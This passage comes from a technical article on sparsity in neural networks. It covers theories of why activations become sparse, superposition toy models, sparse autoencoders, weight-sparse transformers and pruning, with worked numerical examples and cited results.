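$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial p_i} = \langle v_i,\, f - y\rangle = p_i\|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\max(0,p_j)\langle v_i, v_j\rangle - \langle v_i, y\rangle ,$$

where the angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. At the start of training, the outgoing weights are random with an average of zero, and they are unrelated to each other and to the label. Averaged over the random draw, the second and third terms vanish. The first is always positive. So raising an active neuron's activation increases the loss on average, and gradient descent lowers it.

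Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 and its one outgoing weight is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The output is then 2 or $-2$, and the derivative of the loss (half the squared error) with respect to the activation is $2-y$ or $2+y$, respectively. The average derivative is 2 for any label $y$. An untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and reducing that noise usually lowers the loss. Li and colleagues proved the same result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

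The argument stops working after the first update, because the outgoing weights then depend on the labels. A neuron whose weights have moved towards the right answer has a large $\langle v_i, y\rangle$, which can outweigh the other terms and push its activation up. Even at the start, the theorem holds only on average. In the example above, a neuron with a weight of $+1$ and a label of 5 has a derivative of $-3$, so its activation grows. The theorem also doesn't show that activations reach zero. The share of active neurons in T5-Base kept falling for some time and then stayed roughly level, and the theorem can't explain either the continued fall or the levelling off.

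### The flat-minima account

In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain sparsity during the rest of training. A minimum is a setting of the weights at which no small change reduces the loss. It is flat if small changes barely raise the loss and sharp if they raise it steeply. Gradient descent on small random batches is noisy, and many researchers think this noise pushes the network out of sharp minima but leaves it in flat ones.

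The flat-minima account allows deep networks, ordinary training and any number of steps, while earlier accounts assumed much more about the network or its training. Li and colleagues' theorem covers only one layer and one training step. According to Peng and colleagues, Andriushchenko and colleagues covered all of training, but only for two-layer networks and a special training method designed to find flat regions. An account by Bricken and colleagues applies to deep networks but requires adding random noise to the training examples. Another proof uses ordinary training but only works for two-layer networks in which each hidden neuron receives a single input.

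It starts from the gradient of the incoming weights. In a ReLU layer, the gradient for the weight from input $x_j$ to neuron $i$ is $g_i x_j$ if the neuron is active and zero if it isn't, where $g_i$ is how strongly the loss responds to the neuron's activation. Squaring these gradients and adding them up gives $\|x\|^2 g_i^2$ for each active neuron and nothing for the others. The average total over the training examples is therefore the average number of active neurons multiplied by the average contribution of each one. For the cross-entropy loss, Peng and colleagues show that this total also equals a curvature measure they call augmented flatness. (Despite the name, a lower value means a flatter minimum.) Dividing gives

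$$\text{average number of active neurons} = \frac{\text{augmented flatness}}{\text{average of } \|x\|^2 g_i^2 \text{ over active neurons}} .$$

If the augmented flatness is 600 and each active neuron contributes 3 on average, there are 200 active neurons. Transformers apply the same weights to every token, so for them the calculation gives each token its own copy of the weights and uses the curvature of that expanded network.

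The equation holds for untrained ReLU networks as well as trained ones, so it can't explain by itself why sparsity appears. Activations become sparser only if the ratio falls during training. Peng and colleagues measured the ratio in vision transformers trained on two image datasets, and found that the numerator and denominator both rose, but the denominator rose faster. The networks therefore became sharper by this measure while their activations became sparser. Flatness may have kept the numerator from rising even more, but the ratio fell because the denominator grew. Peng and colleagues say they have no theoretical explanation for how these quantities behave.

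They also used the equation to make networks sparser. They stopped the inputs to each MLP from shrinking, which keeps the denominator from falling. They also added trainable offsets to the tokens to increase training noise, and replaced ReLU with a function that gets steeper as its input grows. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-1K, a subset with 1,000 categories, the share of active neurons on test images fell from 8.7% to 5.5%, while accuracy fell only from 77.35% to 76.77%. This fits the account, although the main comparison changed all three things at once. It also means that design choices can cut the share of active neurons by more than a third with little effect on accuracy.

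A ReLU neuron that outputs zero is also insensitive, meaning that a small change to its input leaves its output unchanged. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues separated the two properties by building activation functions with a flat stretch at a nonzero value. In most layers, training moved at least 70% of the neurons onto the flat stretch, where they were insensitive but had nonzero activations. Training therefore seems to favour insensitive neurons, which output zeros in a ReLU network. Counting zeros could miss this effect entirely in a network with a different activation function.

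Networks with the same architecture can also differ greatly in sparsity. Peng and colleagues' unmodified T5-Base had about 30% of its neurons active on test data, eleven times the average that Li and colleagues reported. Both teams trained on web text from the same collection, so the gap probably comes from a difference in training. A sparsity figure means little without a comparison network trained in the same way.

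### Forcing a network to be sparse

In the experiments so far, sparsity was a by-product of training. Li and colleagues also imposed it directly. From the first training step, they kept only the 128 largest of the 3,072 activations in each MLP of a vision transformer and set the rest to zero, so at most 4.2% of the neurons were active for any input. The ordinary version averaged 6.3% after training, which is only moderately above the cap.

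They trained both versions on ImageNet-1K with some of the labels replaced by random ones, and tested them on correctly labelled images.

| Random training labels | Ordinary network | At most 128 active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| 40% | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| 80% | 25.35% | 30.80% |

When 80% of the labels were random, the ordinary network's accuracy on test images began to fall after about 45,000 steps while its accuracy on training images kept rising, which suggests it was memorising the wrong labels. The capped network kept improving until the end of training. It was also two to three percentage points more accurate on images with added visual noise.

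The cap seems to have made memorising harder without making it harder to learn the real categories. Sparse activations alone don't show that a network has memorised less, because they can also result from training on labels that can only be memorised. In the earlier experiment, networks became sparser on their own as the share of random labels rose to 70%.

It is also unclear whether limiting the number of active neurons would help against shortcuts. If a few neurons are enough to detect a green background, the limit might leave that shortcut untouched or even favour it.

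### Language models without exact zeros

Most current language models have no exact zeros to count. They use smooth activation functions, and their MLPs multiply two vectors together:

$$\text{output} = W_d\big((W_u x) \odot \sigma(W_g x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\sigma$ is the smooth function. Here $x$ is the input, $W_u x$ is the up-projection, $\sigma(W_g x)$ is the gate, and the product of the last two is the intermediate vector. Each of these four vectors could be sparse to a different degree.

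Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measure how much of each activation vector a model can do without. Their top-$p$ rule keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, stopping once these add up to at least a fraction $p$ of the vector's total, and sets the rest to zero. With $p = 0.9$, the vector $(3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ keeps only its first entry, since 3 is more than 90% of 3.3, so its sparsity (the fraction of entries set to zero) is 0.75. The vector $(1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5)$ has a sparsity of 0 because any three entries make up only 75% of the total, so the rule keeps all four.

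They apply the rule in every layer, lower $p$ step by step, and track the model's average accuracy on nine question-answering and text-completion tasks. The critical sparsity is the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original accuracy. The table gives the critical sparsity of some of the models before any fine-tuning to follow instructions. The number in each model's name is how many billion weights it has.

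| Model | Input | Gate | Up-projection | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 28.5% | 22.8% | 33.0% | 50.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 34.6% | 28.5% | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 43.0% | 42.1% | 42.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemma3-27B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 42.0% | 74.1% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 37.3% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4% | 39.6% | 43.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.9% | 37.3% | 43.1% | 61.0% |
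| Qwen2.5-32B | 54.1% | 40.2% | 52.5% | 65.7% |

The intermediate vector tolerates the most sparsity in every model. Its critical sparsity rises steadily with size in the Gemma family but not in the Qwen family, where the 3-billion-weight model tolerates more than the 32-billion-weight model. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that the uneven proportions of the Qwen models may partly explain this.

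Fine-tuning models to follow instructions also changed the critical sparsity of the intermediate vector, which rose ten points to 84.1% in Gemma3-27B and fell eleven points to 59.8% in Qwen2.5-3B.

Effective rank did not predict this tolerance well. Gate vectors had effective ranks similar to those of intermediate vectors, but the models tolerated the removal of far fewer gate entries.

Critical sparsity is more meaningful than a count of small activations because it depends on whether the model still works. However, the top-$p$ rule chooses which entries to drop separately for every token, so a model could do without 74% of its intermediate activations on any one token and still need every neuron for some token. Critical sparsity therefore doesn't measure how many neurons can be pruned. As with pruning, the dropped activations may also include features that ordinary benchmarks don't require.

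Critical sparsity also varies a lot between tasks. For LLaDA-8B, a model that writes by gradually filling in masked text, critical sparsity was about 33 percentage points higher on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, than on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. Models tended to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where their accuracy was high, but there was no clear trend.

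The 99% rule itself may add to the variation. If a model gets half of a task's questions right, the rule allows its accuracy to drop by only half a percentage point, or five questions in a thousand. A few answers that are right or wrong by chance could therefore change the critical sparsity on a single task, so the averages over nine tasks are more reliable.

### Harder inputs

The sparsity of a representation can also vary between inputs to the same network. Jin and colleagues applied their top-$k$ energy measure to the last hidden state of language models. This is the vector that the final layer produces for the last token of the prompt, and the model uses it to choose the next token. It differs from the MLP activations that Li and colleagues counted, and it is "sparser" when a few entries hold more of its energy.

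Jin and colleagues made the input harder in four ways. They used more difficult mathematics problems, gave multiple-choice questions 15 or 20 answer choices instead of 10, added statements that contradict what the model learned in training, and lengthened the background text from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each change made the last hidden state sparser on average. The contradictory statements raised the share of energy in the top 5% of its entries by about six percentage points.

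The evidence on mathematics comes from two datasets. MATH-500 has 500 problems in five levels of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between level and sparsity had an absolute value above 0.89 for all three measures. DeepMath-103K scores each problem's difficulty on a scale of about 1 to 10, and the correlation between that score and top-10% energy was 0.27 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B.

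These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first correlation appears to compare averages for the five levels, which removes most of the variation between individual problems. A correlation of 0.13 across problems means that difficulty accounts for less than 2% of the variation in sparsity, and a correlation of 0.27 means about 7%. Sparsity can therefore track difficulty across large groups of problems and still be nearly useless for judging a single problem. Jin and colleagues also note that the relationship is noisy for individual examples.

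The pattern also appears mostly in the last layers. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between problem difficulty and top-10% energy was $-0.09$, so harder problems had slightly less concentrated representations. Longer background texts made little difference in the middle layers.

Difficulty may not be the common cause. Extra answer options and longer background texts both lengthen the prompt, so length could account for those two results. The range of 57% to 76% in top-5% energy mentioned earlier comes from a test that put different contexts before a simple question about the colour of mangoes. A true sentence about bananas gave the lowest value, and the single word "Promotion" gave the highest. The "Promotion" prompt is shorter and the question is no harder, so strangeness seems to fit this case better than length or difficulty.

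Jin and colleagues favour an explanation based on familiarity. They trained small transformers from scratch on an artificial network of facts, such as "entity 1 has relation 5 to entity 2", with rules for combining them. In the largest, with 1.3 billion weights, top-5% energy rose from about 27.5% to 31.8% in the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from about 10% to over 60%. The energy then fell back to 27.8% by step 5,000, while accuracy settled at around 75%. In their account, the network first selects a few useful features, then spreads what it has learned over many entries. This second phase has much less effect on unfamiliar inputs, so their representations stay sparser.

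Top-5% energy differed very little between inputs in this experiment. At step 2,500, accuracy was 81% on facts from the training set and 38% on the hardest new ones, but top-5% energy was 29.6% and 30.1%, respectively. Smaller transformers showed no consistent difference. The hardest facts were those that followed from short rules, because short rules often allow several correct answers, so these facts test ambiguity more than long reasoning.

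As a baseline, the largest 5% of a long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve hold about 28% of the energy. The transformer was close to that value before training and again at the end, so by this measure a trained network's dense representation looks the same as an untrained network's.

Jin and colleagues also prove that a related two-phase pattern occurs in a simplified model, but the proof does not explain their experimental result. Its first phase depends on weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training, and they trained their transformers without weight decay. The proof also concerns the average size of the entries, not how unevenly the energy is spread. For example, halving $(3,0,0,0)$ to $(1.5,0,0,0)$ lowers the average size but leaves the top-$k$ energy unchanged.

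In a practical test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of MATH-500 when sparsity was used to choose worked examples that matched each new problem in difficulty, compared with 75.2% when an existing method chose the examples. The difference is seven problems out of 500.

### A few very large entries

Language models sometimes have "massive activations", a few entries that are far larger than the rest. Szatkowski and colleagues think these explain some odd results in the gate vectors of Gemma3-27B, where the largest entries were so big that the smallest may have been lost to rounding. Massive activations distort top-$k$ energy especially strongly because it squares the entries. For example, if a vector has 1,536 entries, the size used in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and one entry is 30 while the others are all 1, its top-5% energy is 40%. Raising the large entry alone to 40 increases the top-5% energy to 53%. That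 increase is twice the effect of the contradictory statements.

The published figures fit this possibility. If a handful of entries hold a fixed share of the energy and the rest follow a bell curve, the top-5% energy of 57% for the sentence about bananas puts about 41% of the energy in that handful. The top-10% energy should then be 67%, which is what Jin and colleagues report. For the word "Promotion", the same calculation puts about 67% of the energy in the handful and gives a top-10% energy of 81%, against a reported 82%. This is only a rough check, because other uneven distributions could produce similar pairs of numbers. The effective ranks reported for the same prompts can't be used to decide between them, because they are higher than the paper's own formula allows given these energies.

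If a few large entries drive the measure, a hidden state can be sparser by this measure without involving fewer features. An entry with almost the same large value for every input carries little information about any of them. The top-$k$ energy would rise whenever the remaining entries, which hold most of the information, became smaller. Recomputing the measure without the few largest entries, or after subtracting each entry's average over many inputs, would show whether this happens, but Jin and colleagues report neither test.

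## Features spread over many neurons

The number of active neurons matches the number of features present only if each feature has its own neuron, which is often not the case. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. It can also spread one feature over dozens of neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must carry three features: fur, wings and wheels. Each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. To keep the geometry simple, these neurons have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. The features get three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to each other:

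$$\text{fur} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{wings} = (-0.5,\;0.87), \qquad \text{wheels} = (-0.5,\;-0.87).$$

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction entry by entry, adds up the products and applies a ReLU.

| Present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Fur reading | Wings reading | Wheels reading |
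|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wings | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wings | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that appears alone is recovered exactly. With only fur present, the sums for wings and wheels are both −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into zero. With two features present, each lowers the other's reading by half, an effect called interference. With all three, the directions cancel and the layer's activations are zero, just as they are when no feature is present.

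One neuron is active for fur, two for wings, two for fur and wings together, and none when all three features are present. Rotating the three directions by the same angle would change these counts but not the readings, as in the earlier rotation example. Rank measures don't help either, because two neurons can't vary in more than two directions.

The number of active ReLU neurons can also differ from the number of active features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports small trained networks that stored three features in two ReLU neurons. The first feature raised both neurons, the second raised one and lowered the other, and the third did the opposite of the second. The first feature alone can therefore activate two neurons, while the second and third, when present together at equal strength, cancel out and activate none.

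### Why rare features share neurons

Sharing neurons is worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present with probability $p$, independently of the others. The network could give fur and wings a neuron each and always output $p$ for wheels, which gives an average squared error of $p(1-p)$. The 120-degree arrangement has an error of 0.5 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, which averages to $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. Its average error is far lower at $p = 0.1$ (0.017 against 0.09) but higher at $p = 0.5$ (0.56 against 0.25), and the two arrangements are equal at $p = 1/3$.

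Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that were free to choose their own directions. Their toy model squeezes a list of $n$ features, $x$, into $m$ hidden numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by feature importance. With five features and two hidden numbers, the network stored more features as $S$ increased. When every feature was always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the final ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had hidden numbers, because nothing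 removed the negative interference.

Sparse features can also share neurons when the hidden neurons have to compute something. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron was used for a single feature when features were present at least 30% of the time, but for many features when they were present only 0.1% of the time. So if the features in the data are sparse, individual neurons may be harder to interpret.

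The amount of overlap also depends on the training settings. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that changing the weight decay changed the degree of superposition in similar toy models with 1,000 features. Two networks trained on the same data could therefore represent different numbers of features with the same number of neurons. The paper also reports that the models represented frequent features better than rare ones.

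Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) came closer to a realistic test, using a small language model trained on children's stories. One of its layers had 8,192 neurons, with at most eight active for any token. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate it. For each new neuron, about 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of what it responded to. One new neuron responded to verbs that follow "they", body parts that follow "own" and time expressions that follow "upon". This shows that compressing a layer into fewer neurons can mix its features, although the new layer learned by copying another layer rather than from text.

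### Addition with waves

A network can also have far fewer features than neurons. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7.

They worked out from the weights that the network does treat it as a clock. It turns each number $a$ into an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a frequency, the number of full turns the angle makes as $a$ goes once round the clock. It stores the angle as a sine and a cosine, and adds two angles with school trigonometry:

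$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

where $\alpha = w_k a$ and $\beta = w_k b$, with a matching formula for the sine. For every possible answer $c$ it then computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. Adding these up over several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out.

To find this structure, the researchers used a Fourier transform to rewrite the weights as sums of waves, then measured the size of each wave. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a significant size in the weights that read in the numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those. They summarized the result with the Gini index, computed on the sizes of the waves instead of the activations of neurons. The index rose sharply late in training, when the network began to answer new sums correctly (a delayed improvement known as grokking).

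The five frequencies were spread over most of the layer's 512 neurons. In 433 of them, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation, and frequency 14 alone accounted for 44 neurons. Most neurons therefore mainly represented one frequency, but counting them would suggest hundreds of features, when the network needs only a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

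Nanda and colleagues used ablation, which means removing part of a network's computation, to confirm that the network relies on these waves. When they kept only the ten directions in the neurons' activations that correspond to the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, the loss halved. Removing only those ten directions raised the loss from about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs also raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

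A rank measure would have given roughly the right number here, since the weights from the neurons to the outputs have almost exactly ten directions. It would not have shown that the directions were waves. Nanda and colleagues had to work that out by hand, and they note that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

### Sparse autoencoders

For most networks nobody knows in advance which directions to look at. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn them from the activations. It is a small network that rewrites each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

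$$z = \text{TopK}(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}z + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, usually many more than $x$ has entries. TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so each $\hat{x}$ uses at most $K$ directions. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. An older version replaces TopK with a ReLU and adds a penalty to the loss:

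$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The sum of the entries of $z$ makes it costly to use many directions at once, and a larger $\lambda$ makes $z$ sparser.

The sparsity of $z$ therefore depends partly on the researcher, who sets $K$ or $\lambda$ and the size of the dictionary. These settings can change the number of features found. In the example of fur, wings and wheels, a dictionary of three directions can describe every combination exactly if several may be active at once. With $K = 1$, an exact description needs six directions, one for each feature and one for each pair. Counting dictionary entries would therefore give either three or six features for the same two neurons, depending on the settings.

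The result also depends on the seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with the penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

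The remaining 70% may still reflect structure in the activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to have a similar counterpart under another seed. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones mattered little individually, but they tended to come from the same low-dimensional regions of activation space, which each autoencoder divided differently. The clock angles above suggest how this could happen. A sine and a cosine trace out a circle, and any pair of perpendicular axes describes that circle equally well, so autoencoders trained with different seeds could learn different axes.

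Even if dictionaries trained from different seeds agree, they could all be wrong in the same way. Korznikov and colleagues could check for such errors directly because the output of their 8,192-neuron layer is a sum of at most eight known directions. They gave a sparse autoencoder the correct dictionary size and $K$. It rebuilt the layer's output with an error of only about 4%, but the average cosine similarity between a true direction and its closest match in the dictionary was 0.465, equivalent to an angle of about 62 degrees. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and random directions would score roughly 0.23 in a space of this size. A transcoder, which learns to predict the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. An autoencoder can therefore describe the activations accurately with features that mostly differ from those the network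 uses.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

Another approach is to train the network so that its features are easier to find. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this with transformers that predict Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, and in the sparsest networks only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

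Researchers looked for circuits, the neurons and connections that carry out one task, in a sparse network. For each of 20 simple tasks, they pruned the network to the smallest circuit that kept the loss on that task at 0.15, or roughly 86% probability on the right answer. They froze each deleted neuron at its average activation instead of setting it to zero. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary dense networks that predicted code equally well.

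One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task had 12 nodes and nine connections. Nodes include neurons and the channels through which layers pass information. One neuron responds to any opening mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

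Another circuit detected whether a list was nested inside another list by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full network did make these mistakes, and so did dense networks of similar ability. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence than circuit size, because a small circuit could be an accident of the pruning method.

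Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense networks of similar capability, and they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding more weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed gave smaller circuits and better predictions. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

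Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance on new text and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. In the sparse network from Gao and colleagues, 15% of nonzero weights passed reliably. In another sparse network, 9.6% did, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of the same network and 0.4% in a standard dense model. Sparse training made a large difference, but most nonzero weights in the sparse networks still had no short rule that passed the test.

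### Too much sparsity

Limiting the number of active neurons can make them easier to interpret, provided the network has enough neurons. Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what individual neurons respond to and then use the descriptions to predict when they would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time for their sparse network and 60% of the time for a dense network with the same loss, where guessing gives 50%. But the sparse network's layers had to be eight times as wide to match the dense network's loss.

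Without that extra width, a tight limit on active units could have the opposite effect. When only one unit could be active at a time, the layer needed a separate unit for "fur and wings" to describe the three features exactly. A layer without room for every such combination would have to use the same unit for several of them. Gao and colleagues found that keeping one activation in four gave better results than weight sparsity alone, but that a much tighter limit worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

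Roy, Misra and Singh (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, argue that extreme sparsity entangles features in general. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct simple computer-generated images, with a sparse autoencoder of 8,192 units attached, and cut the number of active units per image from 500 to 50 during training. On pictures of coloured 3D shapes, the share of dead units rose from 4.8% to 62.7%. The number of specialised units, which carry a lot of information about one property such as shape or wall colour, fell from 905 to 328.

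Specialised units made up about 11.6% of the live units before the cut and 10.7% after it, so we can't conclude that the surviving units became more mixed. When Roy and colleagues used a penalty instead of a fixed limit, 90.6% of the units died and 86 specialised ones remained, again about 11% of the live units. Most of the loss of specialised units therefore seems to come from units that stopped working altogether, which is a drawback of extreme sparsity but isn't entanglement.

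### Imposed and observed sparsity

Nothing in T5-Base's loss rewarded zeros, so the 2.7% of neurons active in it was a result of training. The researchers chose the eight active neurons in Korznikov's layers and the one nonzero weight in 1,000 in Gao's networks, so those figures are not evidence of what the networks learned, though their effect on the loss might be. If a network can meet a strict limit with little loss of accuracy, the task can be done with few active neurons or few connections. That is a fact about the task and the training method, and an unconstrained network may still do the task in another way.

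A circuit found in a sparse network may therefore not exist in a dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two networks by training a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with small translators that convert the activations of each into those of the other. In the sparse network, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one. Translating this change into the dense network made it much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. Both tests used simple tasks and a dense network of only four layers.

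## What pruning removes and what it keeps

Gao and colleagues' sparse networks learned under a limit on their weights, whereas pruning deletes parts of an ordinary network after training. Any feature that survives pruning should therefore be one the dense network already had. But this doesn't hold if researchers retrain the network after pruning, as they very often do. Different pruning methods can also keep different features of the same network.

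### Choosing what to delete

Magnitude pruning zeroes the weights with the smallest absolute values, such as the smallest 30%. This requires no data, but a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on a small input. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.5 on an input that is usually about 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on an input that is usually about 3. The first weight contributes about 0.05 to the neuron's sum and the second about 0.6. Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight first, although it contributes about twelve times as much.

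Wanda, a method designed for language models, avoids this mistake by multiplying each weight by the size of its input:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \|x_j\|_2 .$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to neuron $i$, and $\|x_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input $j$ over some sample text. Wanda then deletes each neuron's lowest-scoring weights. In the example, it would delete the weight of 0.5.

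Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, compare pruning methods by their "perturbation energy", the average squared change that pruning makes to a layer's output:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W\, x\|^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $\Delta W$ is the change in its weights. Magnitude pruning minimises this quantity only if all inputs are equally large and uncorrelated. Wanda takes the sizes of the inputs into account but ignores correlations. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.4, all three inputs have a typical size of 3, and the first two inputs are always equal. The first two contributions cancel, so deleting both of those weights would change nothing. But Wanda scores them at 1.5 each and the third weight at 1.2. If it has to delete two weights, it removes the third and one of the pair, which changes the output considerably.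 A method called SparseGPT also uses the correlations, and so comes closer to minimising $\varepsilon^2$ itself.

Neuron pruning deletes whole neurons, or whole filters in an image network, along with their weights. A simple rule is to delete the neurons whose activations vary least. *Unified Response Geometry for Structured Pruning* (2026) reports that it helps to consider how neurons' activations relate to each other, as well as how much each neuron's activations vary. This makes sense because even a very active neuron may be redundant. However, the effective rank of the activations did not consistently explain the differences in results between networks.

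Deleting individual weights can also make whole layers unnecessary. A ReLU neuron that is positive on every input passes on a weighted sum, which the next layer could compute itself. Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Collapse Can Be Induced by Unstructured Pruning*, found that magnitude pruning pushes neurons towards this behaviour, sometimes throughout a layer. One can then remove the layer with little or no loss of accuracy.

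### What retraining changes

Deleting most of a network's weights usually ruins its accuracy, so many researchers retrain the weights that are left. The best-known way to do this is the lottery ticket procedure, which Frankle and Carbin introduced in 2019. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, describe it in steps:

1. Start from random weights, keep a copy of them, and train the network.
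2. Set a fixed share of the smallest remaining weights to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the saved copy.
4. Retrain the network with the deleted weights held at zero, then return to step 2.

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned ResNet-50, a common image classifier, in rounds. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights and reset the rest to their values from early in training. After eight rounds, $0.8^8$, or 16.8%, of the weights were left, and the network was still as accurate as the unpruned one. The surviving connections and their starting values are called a "winning ticket" because they are enough to learn the task.

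Retraining lets gradient descent change the surviving weights and build new features, so high accuracy afterwards shows what a smaller network can learn, not what the original network contained.

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, found a clear case of this in GoogLeNet, another image classifier. One of their methods deletes some of the input channels that each filter reads. After retraining, it worked remarkably well even when they chose the channels at random. A random choice can't identify the channels that the original network relied on, so the retrained network must have learned to manage with the ones it was given.

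The extra training can also make pruning look more beneficial than it is. GoogLeNet with 60% of its weights removed reached 72.3% accuracy after retraining, about two points above the original network. But the original reached 72.1% when von Rad and Seuffert trained it for another 50 passes through the data.

In large networks it is hard to check whether retraining restores old features or creates new ones. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, therefore used small networks whose features they could read directly. The task was to evaluate a logical formula that is true when all four inputs in at least one group are on. Each neuron learns recognisable weight patterns, or "codes", such as positive weights on all four inputs of a group. In a network of 32 neurons, Bebchuk and Shavit deleted the half of the first-layer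 weights whose removal should raise the loss least, and counted how many of the dense network's codes appeared at the same neurons in the pruned network.

| Network | Accuracy | Dense network's codes at the same neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 77.1% | All |
| Pruned, not retrained | 76.1% | 62.6% |
| Pruned, then fine-tuned | 79.0% | 60.8% |
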